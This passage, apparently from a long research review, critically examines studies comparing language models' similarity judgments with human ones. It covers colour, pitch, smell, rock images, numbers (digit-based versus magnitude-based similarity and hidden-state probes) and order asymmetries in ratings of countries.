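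| LAB formula | .71 | 4 of 93 (4.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 | .62 | 11 of 93 (11.8%) |
| Distance between codes | .60 | 5 of 93 (5.4%) |

Guessing would match about one colour correctly. GPT-3.5 had a lower correlation than LAB but matched more colours correctly. Even when the program missed the right match for a GPT-3.5 colour, it tended to match it with a similar one.

This test is stricter because two tables can correlate highly when they match only on broad groups. If warm colours are close together and far from cold ones in both tables, the correlation will be high even if nothing within each group matches. Kawakita and colleagues cite a case in which the correlation was .95 but none of the finer structure matched.

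The test can also give a low matching rate for two tables that agree perfectly. Rotating or flipping the hexagon of six pure colours leaves the distances between them unchanged, so twelve matchings are equally good. On average they get one colour in six right, no better than guessing. A high matching rate therefore requires the tables to share both the ring and the irregularities of human colour similarity, such as which colours crowd together. GPT-4's ratings evidently share most of these irregularities, which is much stronger evidence than reproducing a colour wheel.

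For the same reason, the low scores of the two formulas don't show that they are badly wrong. The method also compares the sizes of the dissimilarities, not just their order. People tend to reach the end of a rating scale before they reach the largest differences, and GPT-4 used the same scale with similar labels, whereas the formulas' distances aren't confined to a rating scale. Kawakita and colleagues rescaled each table to run from 0 to 1, but this doesn't correct for a curved relationship between the distances and the ratings. It would have been fairer to fit a curve from the formulas' distances to human ratings and use the converted distances for matching.

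Even human judgments often fail this test. The program matched only seven colours correctly between people with and without red-green colour blindness, although the two groups' ratings correlated at .57. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* applied the method to people's descriptions and visual judgments of materials, and found that the two agreed on broad categories but not on individual items.

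Kawakita and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 doesn't simply report distances between colour codes or LAB coordinates. That seems right, but GPT-4 could still be doing a more complicated calculation, such as converting the codes to hue and brightness and giving more weight to hue.

### How averaging shapes the pitch helix

Before mapping the pitch ratings, Marjieh and colleagues smoothed them by replacing each pair's rating with the average for all pairs of tones separated by the same musical interval. The 25 tones make 300 pairs, but the smoothed table contains at most 24 different values, one for each interval from a semitone to two octaves.

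Smoothing imposes a regularity that the original ratings may not have. In the smoothed table, moving every tone up by a semitone leaves all the similarities unchanged. If a map fits the table exactly, the same rigid movement must therefore take each point to the next. In three dimensions, repeating a rigid movement produces points along a straight line, a circle or a helix, or a zigzag version of one of these. The published helix, which comes from GPT-3's ratings, is therefore even largely because of the averaging.

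A full turn of GPT-3's helix takes twelve semitones, or one octave, and the averaging doesn't determine that number. It reflects a spike at twelve semitones in the averages, which the team found for both models and people. The spike is better evidence than the helix because it appears before any scaling. Still, it rests on only 13 pairs, and an average can't show whether all of them had high ratings or just a few. GPT-4 did mention the octave in explaining its ratings for 10 of the 13.

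The correlation of .92 is weaker evidence about octaves than it looks. Only 14 of the 300 pairs are one or two octaves apart, so a model could get a high correlation by rating tones as less similar the further apart they are in pitch.

A model could also get the octaves right by arithmetic. The prompts gave frequencies such as 415.3046975799451 Hz, and going up an octave doubles the frequency. A model that detected the doubling and had learned from its training text that notes an octave apart sound alike would produce the spike. Marjieh and colleagues tested whether the models were matching the frequencies to standard notes by shifting them randomly by 0.1 semitones. The correlations stayed high, at .86 for GPT-3 and .95 for GPT-4. But tones an octave apart still had a frequency ratio between about 1.98 and 2.02, so a model could easily have detected the octave.

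GPT-4's correlation rose slightly after the shift. The team suggests that exact frequencies had led the models to exaggerate the pattern in human ratings. Such exaggeration would be expected if a model applied a rule about octaves more strictly than listeners do.

### Could the models have memorised the human data?

Four of the six human data sets came from earlier publications, so they may have been in the models' training data. Ekman's colour table, for example, was reprinted by Shepard in 1980. The pitch and consonant data were new and could not have been in the training text. If the models were mainly reproducing published tables, their correlations should have been lower for these two sets. Instead, the best correlations average .75 for the two new data sets and .67 for the four old ones, and the highest correlation was for new data. However, the domains differ too much for this comparison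 to be conclusive.

To recite Ekman's table, a model would also have had to match the hex codes in the prompts to the wavelengths in the table. The ratings of 93 colours are stronger evidence against recitation, because Ekman's 91 pairs could account for few of the 4,278 ratings and the prompts contained no human examples.

None of this rules out the possibility that the model memorized general facts, such as that octaves sound alike or that purple lies between red and blue. This is hardly an objection to Marjieh and colleagues' argument, since such facts are part of what text contains about perception. But it weakens the inference that GPT-3 stores pitches in a helix, because a few memorized rules could produce the same ratings.

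### Naming colours in English and Russian

If the models learned about colour from text, their answers might depend on the language of the question. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). Marjieh and colleagues asked 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers to name each of 330 colours from a list of 15 names. They gave the models the same task in both languages, with the colours written as hex codes.

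They compared the answers with an adjusted Rand index. Two sets of answers agree about a pair of colours if both give the two colours the same name or both give them different names. The index measures how often this happens across all pairs, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 scored .59 in English and .54 in Russian, ahead of GPT-3.5 (.50 in both) and GPT-3 (.39 and .35). Data from an earlier laboratory study of English speakers scored about .74 against the new English data, so GPT-4 was some way below human agreement.

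In Russian, GPT-4 separated the two blues. *Siniy* was its most common answer for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. It also made mistakes that people didn't. In English, for example, it called 46 colours turquoise, while people used that name for only 15. Its naming got worse when the team replaced hex codes with coordinates such as LAB, although its similarity ratings had held up after the same change. The team suspects that much of GPT-4's ability to name colours comes from web pages, which are full of hex codes.

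The preprint presented these results as support for the idea that language can reshape perception. The published version is more cautious, noting that English and Russian may just divide the same colour space differently. The naming task can't distinguish these possibilities, but similarity ratings in both languages might. If GPT-4 rated two blues as less similar in Russian than in English, vocabulary alone would be a less convincing explanation.

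### Smell

Smells have no everyday equivalent of a colour's hex code. In *Sniff AI*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 40 people sniff essential oils and extracts and describe them aloud without naming them. A program turned each description into an embedding with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, then chose the scent, out of 20, whose catalogue entry had the most similar embedding. It found the right scent within three guesses in 27.5% of 80 rounds, whereas picking three different scents at random would succeed 15% of the time.

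In a second task, people smelled two scents and described how one differed from the other. The program added the embedding of this description to that of the known scent and looked for the nearest match. It was allowed up to five guesses per round and succeeded in 37.5% of 160 rounds, compared with about 25% for random picks. It guessed peppermint far too often, in 137 of its 648 attempts, and never identified rosemary in either task.

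It's hard to tell from these results what the embeddings contain about smell. The catalogue entry for rosemary gives its Latin name and a chemical registry number but doesn't describe the scent, so the program had to connect "fresh" and "green" with a botanical label. About half the participants also said they had trouble putting smells into words. The experiment had no human guessers, so it isn't clear how well people could have done with the same descriptions.

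Researchers have since tested prompted models on smell. In *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,010 questions, including some about how similar mixtures smell, and the best model answered 64.4% correctly. *Odor Maps from the LLM-derived similarity scores* (2026) builds maps of smells from a language model's similarity scores. *AromaGen* (2026) cites work in which the relations GPT-4o found among smells correlated with human judgments. But nobody seems to have repeated the original six-domain experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026.

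### What images add

Images don't seem to help with plain colours. When Marjieh and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of coloured squares, its ratings correlated with people's at .77, compared with .84 for hex codes. This comparison slightly favours hex codes, because the image prompts contained no example ratings and the team could collect only one answer per pair. Kawakita and colleagues also got slightly fewer correct matches with images than with codes. A hex code already specifies a plain colour completely, so an image gives the model no extra information.

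*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from language models to predict people's similarity judgments of everyday objects. The predictions were right 52% of the time, against an estimated ceiling of 68%. They failed most often when people were judging by colour, followed by texture and shape. A model can apparently learn from text how yellow relates to green and still fail to predict that people will group two objects together because both are yellow.

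Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 types, to test models that accept images. The models rated the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. The team concentrated on GPT-4o and three open models from 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 27B. For comparison, they measured distances between embeddings from a version of CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, and from ResNet-50, an image classifier. Both of these networks process each photograph separately.

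They made an eight-dimensional non-metric map for each model, then rotated, shifted and stretched it to fit a map made from human ratings. Unlike Kawakita's method, this procedure, called Procrustes analysis, knows which rock is which. It asks whether the model's map contains a direction that corresponds to each human dimension. The correlations for four of the dimensions were:

| | Lightness | Grain size | Shininess | Red–green hue |
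|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .93 | .86 | .91 | .32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | .92 | .82 | .86 | .75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | .93 | .86 | .89 | .41 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .91 | .84 | .77 | .52 |
| CLIP | .86 | .84 | .84 | .09 |
| ResNet-50 | .69 | .76 | .71 | .01 |

GPT-4o's low figure for hue was partly due to the number of dimensions. The figure rose from .32 to .80 when the map had ten dimensions instead of eight. Extra dimensions always make fitting easier, but with 360 photographs that alone probably wouldn't explain such a large rise. The ratings seem to have contained information about hue that the eight-dimensional map left out.

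Sanders and colleagues then used the maps to predict how people had classified 120 rocks into ten types. In their model of classification, a rock's similarity to each known example falls off exponentially with distance, as in Shepard's law. The greater its total similarity to the examples of a type, the more likely people are to choose that type. GPT-4o's map accounted for 89% of the variation in people's choices and Llama 4 Scout's for 86%, compared with 83.5% for the map made from human similarity ratings.

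The team suggests that the models' ratings are a less noisy version of human ones. This is plausible, because only one or two people had rated most pairs. A human map based on more ratings might well have done better. GPT-4o's advantage over the human map also shrank to less than one percentage point once the researchers added five more human-rated features and let the weights of all the dimensions vary.

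Close agreement on the dimensions didn't guarantee good predictions of people's choices. Qwen's average correlation with the human map across all eight dimensions was slightly higher than GPT-4o's (.76 against .75), but its map accounted for only 76% of the variation in those choices. One possible reason is that GPT-4o's ratings were averages weighted by token probabilities, while the other models gave whole numbers, which produce more ties. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 4 Scout also gave whole numbers.

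ResNet-50, which learned from images without captions, did worst in both tests, and the four models that can also hold a conversation generally did best. Language may explain this, but so may differences in the networks' size and training, or the fact that only the conversational models compared the two photographs directly. A better test would give the same model either photographs or descriptions of them.

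## Ratings of numbers

A language model given "785" receives the same number a person would, whereas a hex code only stands for a colour. The model can treat the number as a quantity or as a string of three digits. Similarity ratings can show which it relies on, because two numbers can be close in quantity but share few digits, or share most of their digits but be far apart in quantity.

### How people judge numbers

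In 1975, Shepard, Kilpatric and Cunningham asked people how similar the numbers from 0 to 9 are, showing them as digits, words or patterns of dots. Much of the resulting map reflected the numbers' size, whether they were odd or even, and whether they were powers of two or three. Dixon notes in *Numerical comparison processes* (1978) that the map was almost the same whatever form the numbers took. When people judged the digits by their appearance instead, the map depended on how curved the digits were and whether they enclosed a space, as 6 and 8 do.

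In *Combining Dimensions and Features in Similarity-Based Representations*, Navarro and Lee found that a two-dimensional map accounts for 78.6% of the variation in these ratings, while eight overlapping groups of numbers account for 90.9%. In the group model, the similarity of two numbers is the total weight of the groups that contain both, plus a constant of 0.148. For example, 2 and 8 share only the group {2, 4, 8}, which has the largest weight, 0.444, so their similarity is 0.592. That is nearly as high as the 0.611 for the neighbours 7 and 8. The numbers 2 and 7 share no group, so their similarity is just the constant. Five of the eight groups contain mostly numbers of similar size, and Navarro and Lee could replace them with a single line. This line and four groups (powers of two, multiples of three, even numbers and powers of three) accounted for 90.0% of the variation.

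Shepard's team had only four participants, all his colleagues or students at Stanford. Murphy, Rogers and colleagues, in *Beyond Magnitude*, repeated the study with choices instead of ratings, asking which of two numbers was more similar to a third. Sixteen researchers and graduate students produced much the same map as Shepard's participants. The team then compared 23 undergraduates with nine graduate students in mathematics and computer science. To find out what each group's map contained, they tried to predict a property of each digit from its position, using a rule fitted to the other eight. For the undergraduates, the predictions were 77% correct for size but 0% correct for parity (whether a number is odd or even). For the graduate students, they were best for parity (77%) and worse for size (44%). Accuracy can fall to 0% when the map contains no useful information because, with so few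 digits, leaving one out biases the rule towards the wrong answer.

In 1983, Kevin Miller and Rochel Gelman showed people three digits at a time and asked which two went together best and which two least. According to Noël, Rousselle and Mussolin in *Magnitude Representation in Children*, kindergarteners and third graders relied only on size. Sixth graders still relied on size most but also used whether the digits were odd or even, as adults did.

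People don't necessarily use everything they know about numbers when they rate their similarity. In *A new similarity measure to reveal individual differences* (Jansen, Foushee and Griffiths, 2018), 84 adults rated the similarity of twenty numbers below 30, then sorted the numbers by properties such as being prime. How well people sorted the numbers was unrelated to how much weight they gave these properties in their ratings.

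In *Probing LLM Numeracy*, an undated student paper, Nimonkar had GPT-4 rate the similarity of pairs of numbers from 0 to 19. A map made from the ratings placed the numbers along a curve in order of size, and Nimonkar concluded that GPT-4 represents numbers much as a kindergartener does. But GPT-4 could ignore parity in its ratings and still be able to tell odd from even. Its ratings also had almost no correlation (.018) with those of twenty Australian undergraduates, but this is weak evidence of a difference. The students' average ratings barely varied from pair to pair, so noise may have hidden much of their pattern.

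### Two ways for numbers to be close

In the 2025 number study, Marjieh and colleagues compared models' ratings with two explicit distances. One was edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), which counts changes of digits. The other was based on the logarithms of the numbers:

d(x, y) = 1 − e^(−|log x − log y|)

This is the same as 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The distance from 2 to 4 is therefore 0.5, and so is the distance from 400 to 800. (The team added 0.0001 to every number because zero has no logarithm.)

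The logarithm comes from experiments in which people say which of two numbers is larger. They answer faster when the numbers are further apart, and faster for 2 and 3 than for 7 and 8, although both pairs differ by 1. One explanation, which Noël and colleagues describe, is that people place numbers on a mental line that is increasingly compressed for larger numbers. If distance on that line is the difference between logarithms, then 1 − d(x, y) is Shepard's exponential law of similarity.

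The number 785 is closer to 685 than to 791 by edit distance, since turning it into 685 takes one edit and turning it into 791 takes two, but it is closer to 791 by logarithmic distance. To put both distances on the same scale, the team divided each by its largest value (3 for edit distance and almost exactly 1 for logarithmic distance) and subtracted the result from 1.

| Compared with 785 | Edits | Logarithmic distance | Similarity by edits | Similarity by logarithm |
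|---|---|---|---|---|
| 685 | 1 | 0.127 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 791 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

Someone who gave the two similarities equal weight would rate 685 as more similar to 785 than 791 is (0.77 against 0.66). They would choose 791 only if they gave edit distance less than about 26% of the weight, so even a modest influence from shared digits can change the answer.

### What the models' ratings follow

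The six models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In every model's table, numbers of similar size tended to have high ratings. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also produced square blocks along the diagonal, and the tables contained fainter diagonal stripes away from it. Such stripes appear when numbers like 685 and 785, which are a hundred apart but share two digits, get high ratings.

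To measure these patterns, Marjieh and colleagues fitted each model's ratings with a weighted sum of the two similarities:

rating = α + β × (similarity by edits) + γ × (similarity by logarithm)

They then calculated how much of the variation in the ratings this sum explained, and how much each similarity explained by itself. They did this for the original prompt and for the versions that labelled the numbers as quantities, with int(), or as strings, with str(). These are the averages over the six models:

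| Prompt | Both | Logarithm alone | Edits alone | Added by edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .726 | .61 | .21 | .12 |
| int() | .72 | .65 | .16 | .08 |
| str() | .62 | .41 | .31 | .21 |

The last column is the first minus the second, or what edit distance explains that the logarithm doesn't. Because the two distances overlap, this difference is the fairest measure of how string-like the ratings are. The labels moved it in the expected directions, but it stayed above zero even with int().

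With the plain difference between the numbers in place of logarithmic distance, the two predictors together explained only 57% of the variation in the original ratings. The models seem to compress large numbers somewhat as people do. However, the regression didn't include parity or common factors, so it can't show whether the models also used these properties. They might account for some of the 27% of variation left unexplained when logarithmic distance was used.

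Chance had a fairly small effect on the ratings. When the team repeated the original experiment at a temperature of 0.7, the correlation between the new and old ratings ranged from .79 for Mixtral to .96 for Claude.

### The same numbers in other bases

Writing a number in another base changes its digits but not its size. In base 8, where each place is worth eight times the one to its right, 785 becomes 1421, 685 becomes 1255 and 791 becomes 1427. This puts 791 one edit from 785, and 685 three edits away. If a model had only learned that certain decimal numbers go together, its ratings shouldn't follow edit distance in an unfamiliar base.

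The team had GPT-4o and both Llama models rate the same thousand numbers in bases 4 and 8, with the base named in the prompt. Edit distance helped to explain the ratings in every case. For two of the models, it mattered more in base 4 than in base 10:

| | Logarithm alone | Edits alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, base 10 | .43 | .36 |
| GPT-4o, base 4 | .30 | .43 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base 10 | .78 | .11 |
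| Llama-3.1-70B, base 4 | .34 | .37 |

The influence of digits is therefore not limited to common decimal numbers. But it may increase in base 4 simply because a model that can't easily work out the size of 30101, which is 785 written in base 4, has little to compare except the digits. Base 4 also needs up to five digits for these numbers, so the models probably had to read many of them as more than one token, a complication the original experiment avoided.

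### Choosing a test tube

Similarity judgments have no correct answer, so Marjieh and colleagues also gave the models a task that has one. A prompt asked for a compound at about 785 parts per million and offered two test tubes, one at 685 and one at 791. The model had to choose the tube with the more similar concentration, which is clearly the one at 791.

The team built thousands of such problems. They made the wrong option by subtracting 1 from the first digit of the target, and the right one by keeping the first digit and changing the others. They also made problems with five-digit numbers, such as a target of 25337 with options of 15337 and 26886, and they tried the options in both orders. These are the wrong choices, averaged over the two orders:

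| | Three digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

The other three models fell between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B.

In Marjieh and colleagues' task, the wrong option always shared more digits with the target. They treat every wrong choice as a sign of string bias, but it could also come from a general inability to compare numbers. A model that chose at random would be wrong 50% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B came close to that with five digits. Adding problems in which the wrong option shares no digits with the target would help separate the two explanations. If a model made as many mistakes on those, shared digits wouldn't be the cause.

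String-like similarity ratings are also a poor guide to which models will make string-like mistakes. Edit distance alone explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and 11% in Llama-3.1-70B's, so GPT-4o's ratings were much more string-like. But GPT-4o made almost no mistakes with the test tubes, while Llama-3.1-70B made them in about one problem in nine.

### Both distances in Llama's hidden states

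Because Llama-3.1-8B is an open model, the team could also examine its hidden states. They used the one at the final colon of the prompt, just before the model gives its rating. They trained one linear probe to predict the edit distance between the two numbers from this hidden state, and another to predict the logarithmic distance. Each probe learned from 9,500 random pairs. The team compared all the layers, chose layer 25 and tested the probes on every pair of numbers below 500. The table shows how the probes' predictions correlated with each distance:

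| | Edit distance | Logarithmic distance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on edit distance | .650 | .527 |
| Probe trained on logarithmic distance | .393 | .917 |

Logarithmic distance and edit distance correlate at just .266, so a probe given only logarithmic distance could predict edit distance with a correlation of about .27. The first probe reached .650, so the hidden state must contain further information about the digits.

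The probes didn't separate the two distances cleanly. If the second probe's errors were unrelated to edit distance, its predictions would correlate with edit distance at about .917 × .266, or .24, but the actual correlation is .393. For the first probe, the same calculation gives .17 for logarithmic distance, far below the actual .527. Marjieh and colleagues see this as a sign that the model entangles strings and quantities. The overlap could also come partly from how the probes were trained, because a probe uses anything in the hidden state that improves its predictions, and numerical size helps a little in predicting edit distance.

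Marjieh and colleagues chose both distances and trained the probes to find them, so the probes' success doesn't show that the model organises numbers by either one. They also applied multidimensional scaling to the probes' outputs. One map showed numbers along a scale and the other showed a pattern of shared digits, but any probes that had learned their tasks well would produce similar maps. To find out whether the model uses either distance when it gives a rating, researchers would have to alter the relevant part of the hidden state and see whether the rating changed. Marjieh and colleagues leave this test to future work.

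The result may also depend on the prompt, since the Llama probes were trained on only one. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained linear probes to read the logarithm of a number from the hidden states of Mistral-7B. The probes explained over 99.8% of the variation on a data set that mixed ordinary decimals with scientific notation, but only 51% for numbers in scientific papers, where numbers play many different roles. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), linear probes did poorly at reading a model's answers to three-digit arithmetic problems, but other kinds of probe read them accurately from the deeper layers.

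### Where shared digits might come from

Edit distance describes the ratings but doesn't explain how a model produces them. Models may store a number digit by digit. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) used probes that read each digit as a position on a circle, and in the best layer of Mistral 7B they identified every number in the test set. If a model stores 785 as 7, 8 and 5, then 785 shares two of its three parts with 685. The probes also worked to some extent on number words such as "twenty-two", with up to 68.6% accuracy in Llama 3 8B, although they were trained only on digits. So the similarity of 685 and 785 may come from the values of their hundreds, tens and units rather than from their written characters.

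A repeating pattern could have the same effect. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that different families of models develop nearly the same wave-like embeddings for numbers. A wave that repeats every hundred, for example, has the same height at 685 and 785. A model that combined such waves could rate these numbers as similar without comparing their digits.

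Later studies disagree about how much a number's size matters compared with its written form, partly because they measure different things. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that the logarithm of a number explains 55–63% of the variation in dissimilarities between hidden states, while the number of digits explains only 8–15%. But the number of digits doesn't test the effect of shared digits, since 685, 785 and 791 all have three digits. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compared numbers as strings more directly, in 24 text embedding models. In 19 of them, the similarity of two numbers followed their written form more closely than their numerical distance. Some of these 19 were recent, large models, so scale alone doesn't seem to remove the effect.

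### A blend or an ambiguous question?

The number ratings are better evidence than a familiar-looking map because the team compared two explicit explanations, either of which could have failed. The team also found a pattern absent from the published human maps, which makes it less likely that the models were just repeating what psychologists have written about numbers.

It is less certain that people would answer differently. Marjieh and colleagues collected no human ratings, and studies of the numbers from 0 to 9 can't reveal an effect of edit distance, because any two different digits are one edit apart. People also don't always treat longer numbers as single quantities. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) describes experiments in which the time people took to compare two-digit numbers jumped at the boundaries between decades, and others in which people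 seemed to process tens and units separately. So people might well rate 685 and 785 as more alike than they would if they judged by size alone.

They might also ask what "similar" means. Shepard's participants produced one map when they judged the appearance of digits and another when they judged the numbers, but this doesn't suggest that they confused the two. The models' prompt didn't specify which kind of similarity to judge, so giving some weight to both may be sensible.

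If ambiguity were the whole explanation, a clear enough question should remove the effect of edit distance. The int() label reduced the contribution of edit distance from 12 percentage points to 8. Asking GPT-4o how "close" two numbers were, instead of how "similar", had much the same effect, but the stripes remained, especially among larger numbers. Neither change makes the question completely clear, so a prompt that explicitly told the model to compare quantities and ignore the digits would be a better test.

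Telling a model to ignore a property might not work perfectly, since people also find this hard. Murphy and colleagues asked another 23 undergraduates not to think about the size of numbers, which people normally rely on. Parity then became perfectly predictable from the map of their ratings, but size was still 88% predictable.

GPT-4o's near-perfect choices in the test-tube task suggest that much of the string-like pattern in its ratings comes from the ambiguity of the rating question. Digits may still have had some influence once the question was clear, because in the 785 example a model could give edit distance up to about a quarter of the weight and still choose correctly. Ambiguity can't fully explain the pattern in Llama-3.1-8B's ratings, since that model made many mistakes even when the question was about concentrations.

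The regression can't show whether a model blends the two distances within each rating. The model might instead compare 685 and 785 by their digits and 785 and 791 by their size, and a weighted sum could still fit the table fairly well. Models that reason in writing before they answer might help distinguish these possibilities. Such a model could solve the test-tube problem by subtraction, since the differences are 100 and 6, but subtraction alone isn't enough to produce a similarity rating. The written reasoning for a rating might show whether the model compared quantities, digits or both, if it accurately reflected how the model reached its answer.

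## Do language models reproduce Tversky's effects?

Tversky thought that people's similarity judgments break the metric axioms. A language model that judged similarity by the distance between its vectors for two words would have to obey those axioms, which is why Ku and colleagues consider his criticism directly relevant to AI systems. The earliest evidence comes from word vectors, which researchers studied before they had models they could prompt.

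### One vector for each word

Word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) give each word the same vector in every sentence. Researchers usually compare two of these vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. This measure is symmetric because it's calculated by multiplying the numbers in one vector by those in the other, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Cosines also obey a version of the triangle inequality. For any vectors a, b and c, the angle between a and c can't exceed the angle between a and b plus the angle between b and c. If the cosines for the first two pairs, a and b and b and c, are 0.9, each angle is about 26°, so the angle between a and c is at most about 52° and its cosine is at least 0.62.

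Word associations don't follow these rules. "Asteroid" goes with "belt" and "belt" goes with "buckle", but "asteroid" and "buckle" have little to do with each other. *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation* (Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths, 2017) used responses from about 6,000 people, who read cue words and wrote down the first word that came to mind. For more than 85% of the word pairs, the association was at least ten times as strong in one direction as in the other.

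They tried to get asymmetry out of the vectors by turning them into probabilities. The probability that word a brings b to mind is

p(b|a) = e^(a·b) / Z(a)

where Z(a) is the sum of e^(a·w) over every word w in the vocabulary. The numerator is the same in both directions, so dividing one probability by the other leaves

p(b|a) / p(a|b) = Z(b) / Z(a)

The asymmetry therefore depends on one number for each word, much as in Nosofsky's account of human judgments. These ratios had a rank correlation with the ratios in people's associations of .48 for the largest set of GloVe vectors and .20 for word2vec. But the probabilities didn't reproduce people's violations of the triangle inequality. When a was strongly associated with b, and b with c, a and c were often nearly unrelated in people's associations but never in the vectors.

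A topic model, which describes each word by how likely it is to occur in various topics, did reproduce this pattern. It can put "belt" in one topic with "asteroid" and in another with "buckle". It also reached .49 for asymmetry after learning from only 8 million words. Association isn't quite the same as similarity, though. People may say "belt" after "asteroid" because they know the phrase "asteroid belt", even if they see no resemblance.

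Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, tested analogies instead. With word vectors, the relation between two words is the difference between their vectors, so queen − king + man gives a vector close to the one for woman. Across 500 comparisons, about 1,000 people rated how similar two such relations were from 1 to 7, and some people saw the relations in the reverse order. The average rating was 4.76 when "angry : smile" came before "exhausted : run" and 2.36 in the other order. Order made a significant difference at the 5% level for 77 of the 500 comparisons, compared with about 25 expected by chance.

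Chen and colleagues also made twelve sets of three word pairs that they expected to violate the triangle inequality. In one set, nurse and patient are like mother and baby, and mother and baby are like frog and tadpole, but nurse and patient aren't much like frog and tadpole. Across the sets, people's ratings of the three kinds of comparison averaged 5.44, 5.43 and 2.99, in that order. The cosines from word2vec and GloVe did not differ significantly among the three.

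Adding a constant to the distances would remove the violation, as it would for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, so the ratings alone don't rule out a spatial representation. The failure of these particular vectors to predict the drop in the third rating is better evidence against them.

Chen and colleagues concluded that better word vectors couldn't solve the problem. That is true if each word has one fixed vector and the comparison is a distance, but a prompted model doesn't have to work this way. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), analogies completed by six language models received higher average ratings than those completed by people. However, good completions don't show whether a model would judge the same analogy differently in the other order.

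### Why a prompted rating can change with the order

When a model processes "How similar is North Korea to China?", its hidden states for "China" can depend on "North Korea", but those for "North Korea" can't depend on "China", which comes later. Swapping the countries reverses this dependence, so the model calculates its rating from different hidden states, and nothing in the calculation guarantees that it will be the same. If the two ratings are always equal, the model must have learned to treat the questions alike.

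Any prompted model can give asymmetric similarity ratings. To reproduce Tversky's effect, it must give a higher rating when the less prominent country is compared to the more prominent one than in the reverse order.

### Twenty-one pairs of countries

*Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* repeated Tversky and Gati's experiment with their 21 pairs of countries. Uprety and his co-workers asked eight models for ratings from 0 to 20: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B, three sizes of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3. They used temperatures of 0.001, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and three wordings:

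- "assess the degree to which A is similar to B"
- "is A similar to B?"
- "how similar are A and B?"

For each of the 96 combinations of model, temperature and wording, the team tested whether the average rating was higher when the less prominent country came first. They also put both orders in a single prompt and asked for two ratings. They expected people to give the same rating twice then, so they counted a combination as human-like only if it showed the order effect with separate prompts and no significant difference with the combined prompt.

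Nine of the 96 combinations met both criteria, according to the paper, but its table lists only eight:

| Model | Wording | Temperature | p for order effect | Both orders in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | how similar are A and B | 1.0 | .024 | p = .859 |
| Mistral 7B | how similar are A and B | 1.5 | .046 | p = .391 |
| Llama 3 8B | is A similar to B | 0.001 | .022 | identical ratings |
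| Llama 3 8B | is A similar to B | 0.5 | .018 | identical ratings |
| Llama 2 13B | degree to which A is similar to B | 0.5 | .036 | p = .773 |
| Llama 2 13B | degree to which A is similar to B | 1.5 | .034 | p = .848 |
| Llama 2 70B | how similar are A and B | 0.5 | .017 | p = .051 |
| GPT-4 | degree to which A is similar to B | 0.5 | .035 | identical ratings |

Uprety and colleagues say that the models mostly don't show significant asymmetry, but they conclude that GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B match human judgments in some settings. The results don't support even this conclusion. With a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce a significant order effect in about five of the 96 tests. If the tests were independent, eight or more would be significant about 11% of the time. But they share the same countries and models, so false positives may cluster, which would make a high count more likely than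 that. None of the eight significant results would remain significant after a standard correction for 96 tests, which requires a p-value below about .0005.

The paper doesn't give the number of combinations that passed the order test alone, which would be more informative. If that number were much higher than nine, chance would be a less likely explanation. The team also tested for an effect in only one direction. If about as many combinations had shown a significant effect in the opposite direction, the eight in the table would look like noise.

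GPT-4 met the criteria in only one of its twelve combinations. If it rated less prominent countries as more similar to prominent ones, the effect should also appear with the same wording at a temperature of 0.001, where answers barely vary by chance. But the effect in people was only 0.42 points on a 20-point scale. A model that answers in whole numbers would match it by changing its rating by one point for nine of the 21 pairs, and a test with so few pairs could easily miss that.

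The combined prompt is also a doubtful test of whether models judge similarity as people do. Aguilar and Medin found an asymmetry in people's ratings only when the same people rated both directions. A model that has just written its first rating can repeat it for the second, so identical ratings don't show that the ratings would match if the model were asked about each direction separately.

### Prominence or position?

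Tversky expected the asymmetry to disappear with questions like "how similar are A and B?", because they don't ask how similar one country is to the other. Yet three of the eight combinations in the table used this wording. The effect appeared in 9% of the 32 combinations with this wording and 8% of the 64 with the other two. Mistral showed it only with "how similar are A and B?"

One possible cause is position bias, in which an item's place in the prompt affects the answer. If a model gave more weight to whichever country came first, China's many distinctive features would lower the rating when China came first, whatever the wording. People might also treat the first country in an undirected question as the subject, so these results don't disprove Tversky's explanation, but they show that reversing the countries isn't enough to test it.

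Order can have large effects on models even where it has no significant effect on people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a study about men and women in different professions, varying which sex came first. Neither order nor its interaction with profession had a significant effect on people, but both had significant effects on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The effect sizes (η²) for the interaction were .285 and .377 respectively, compared with .002 for people.

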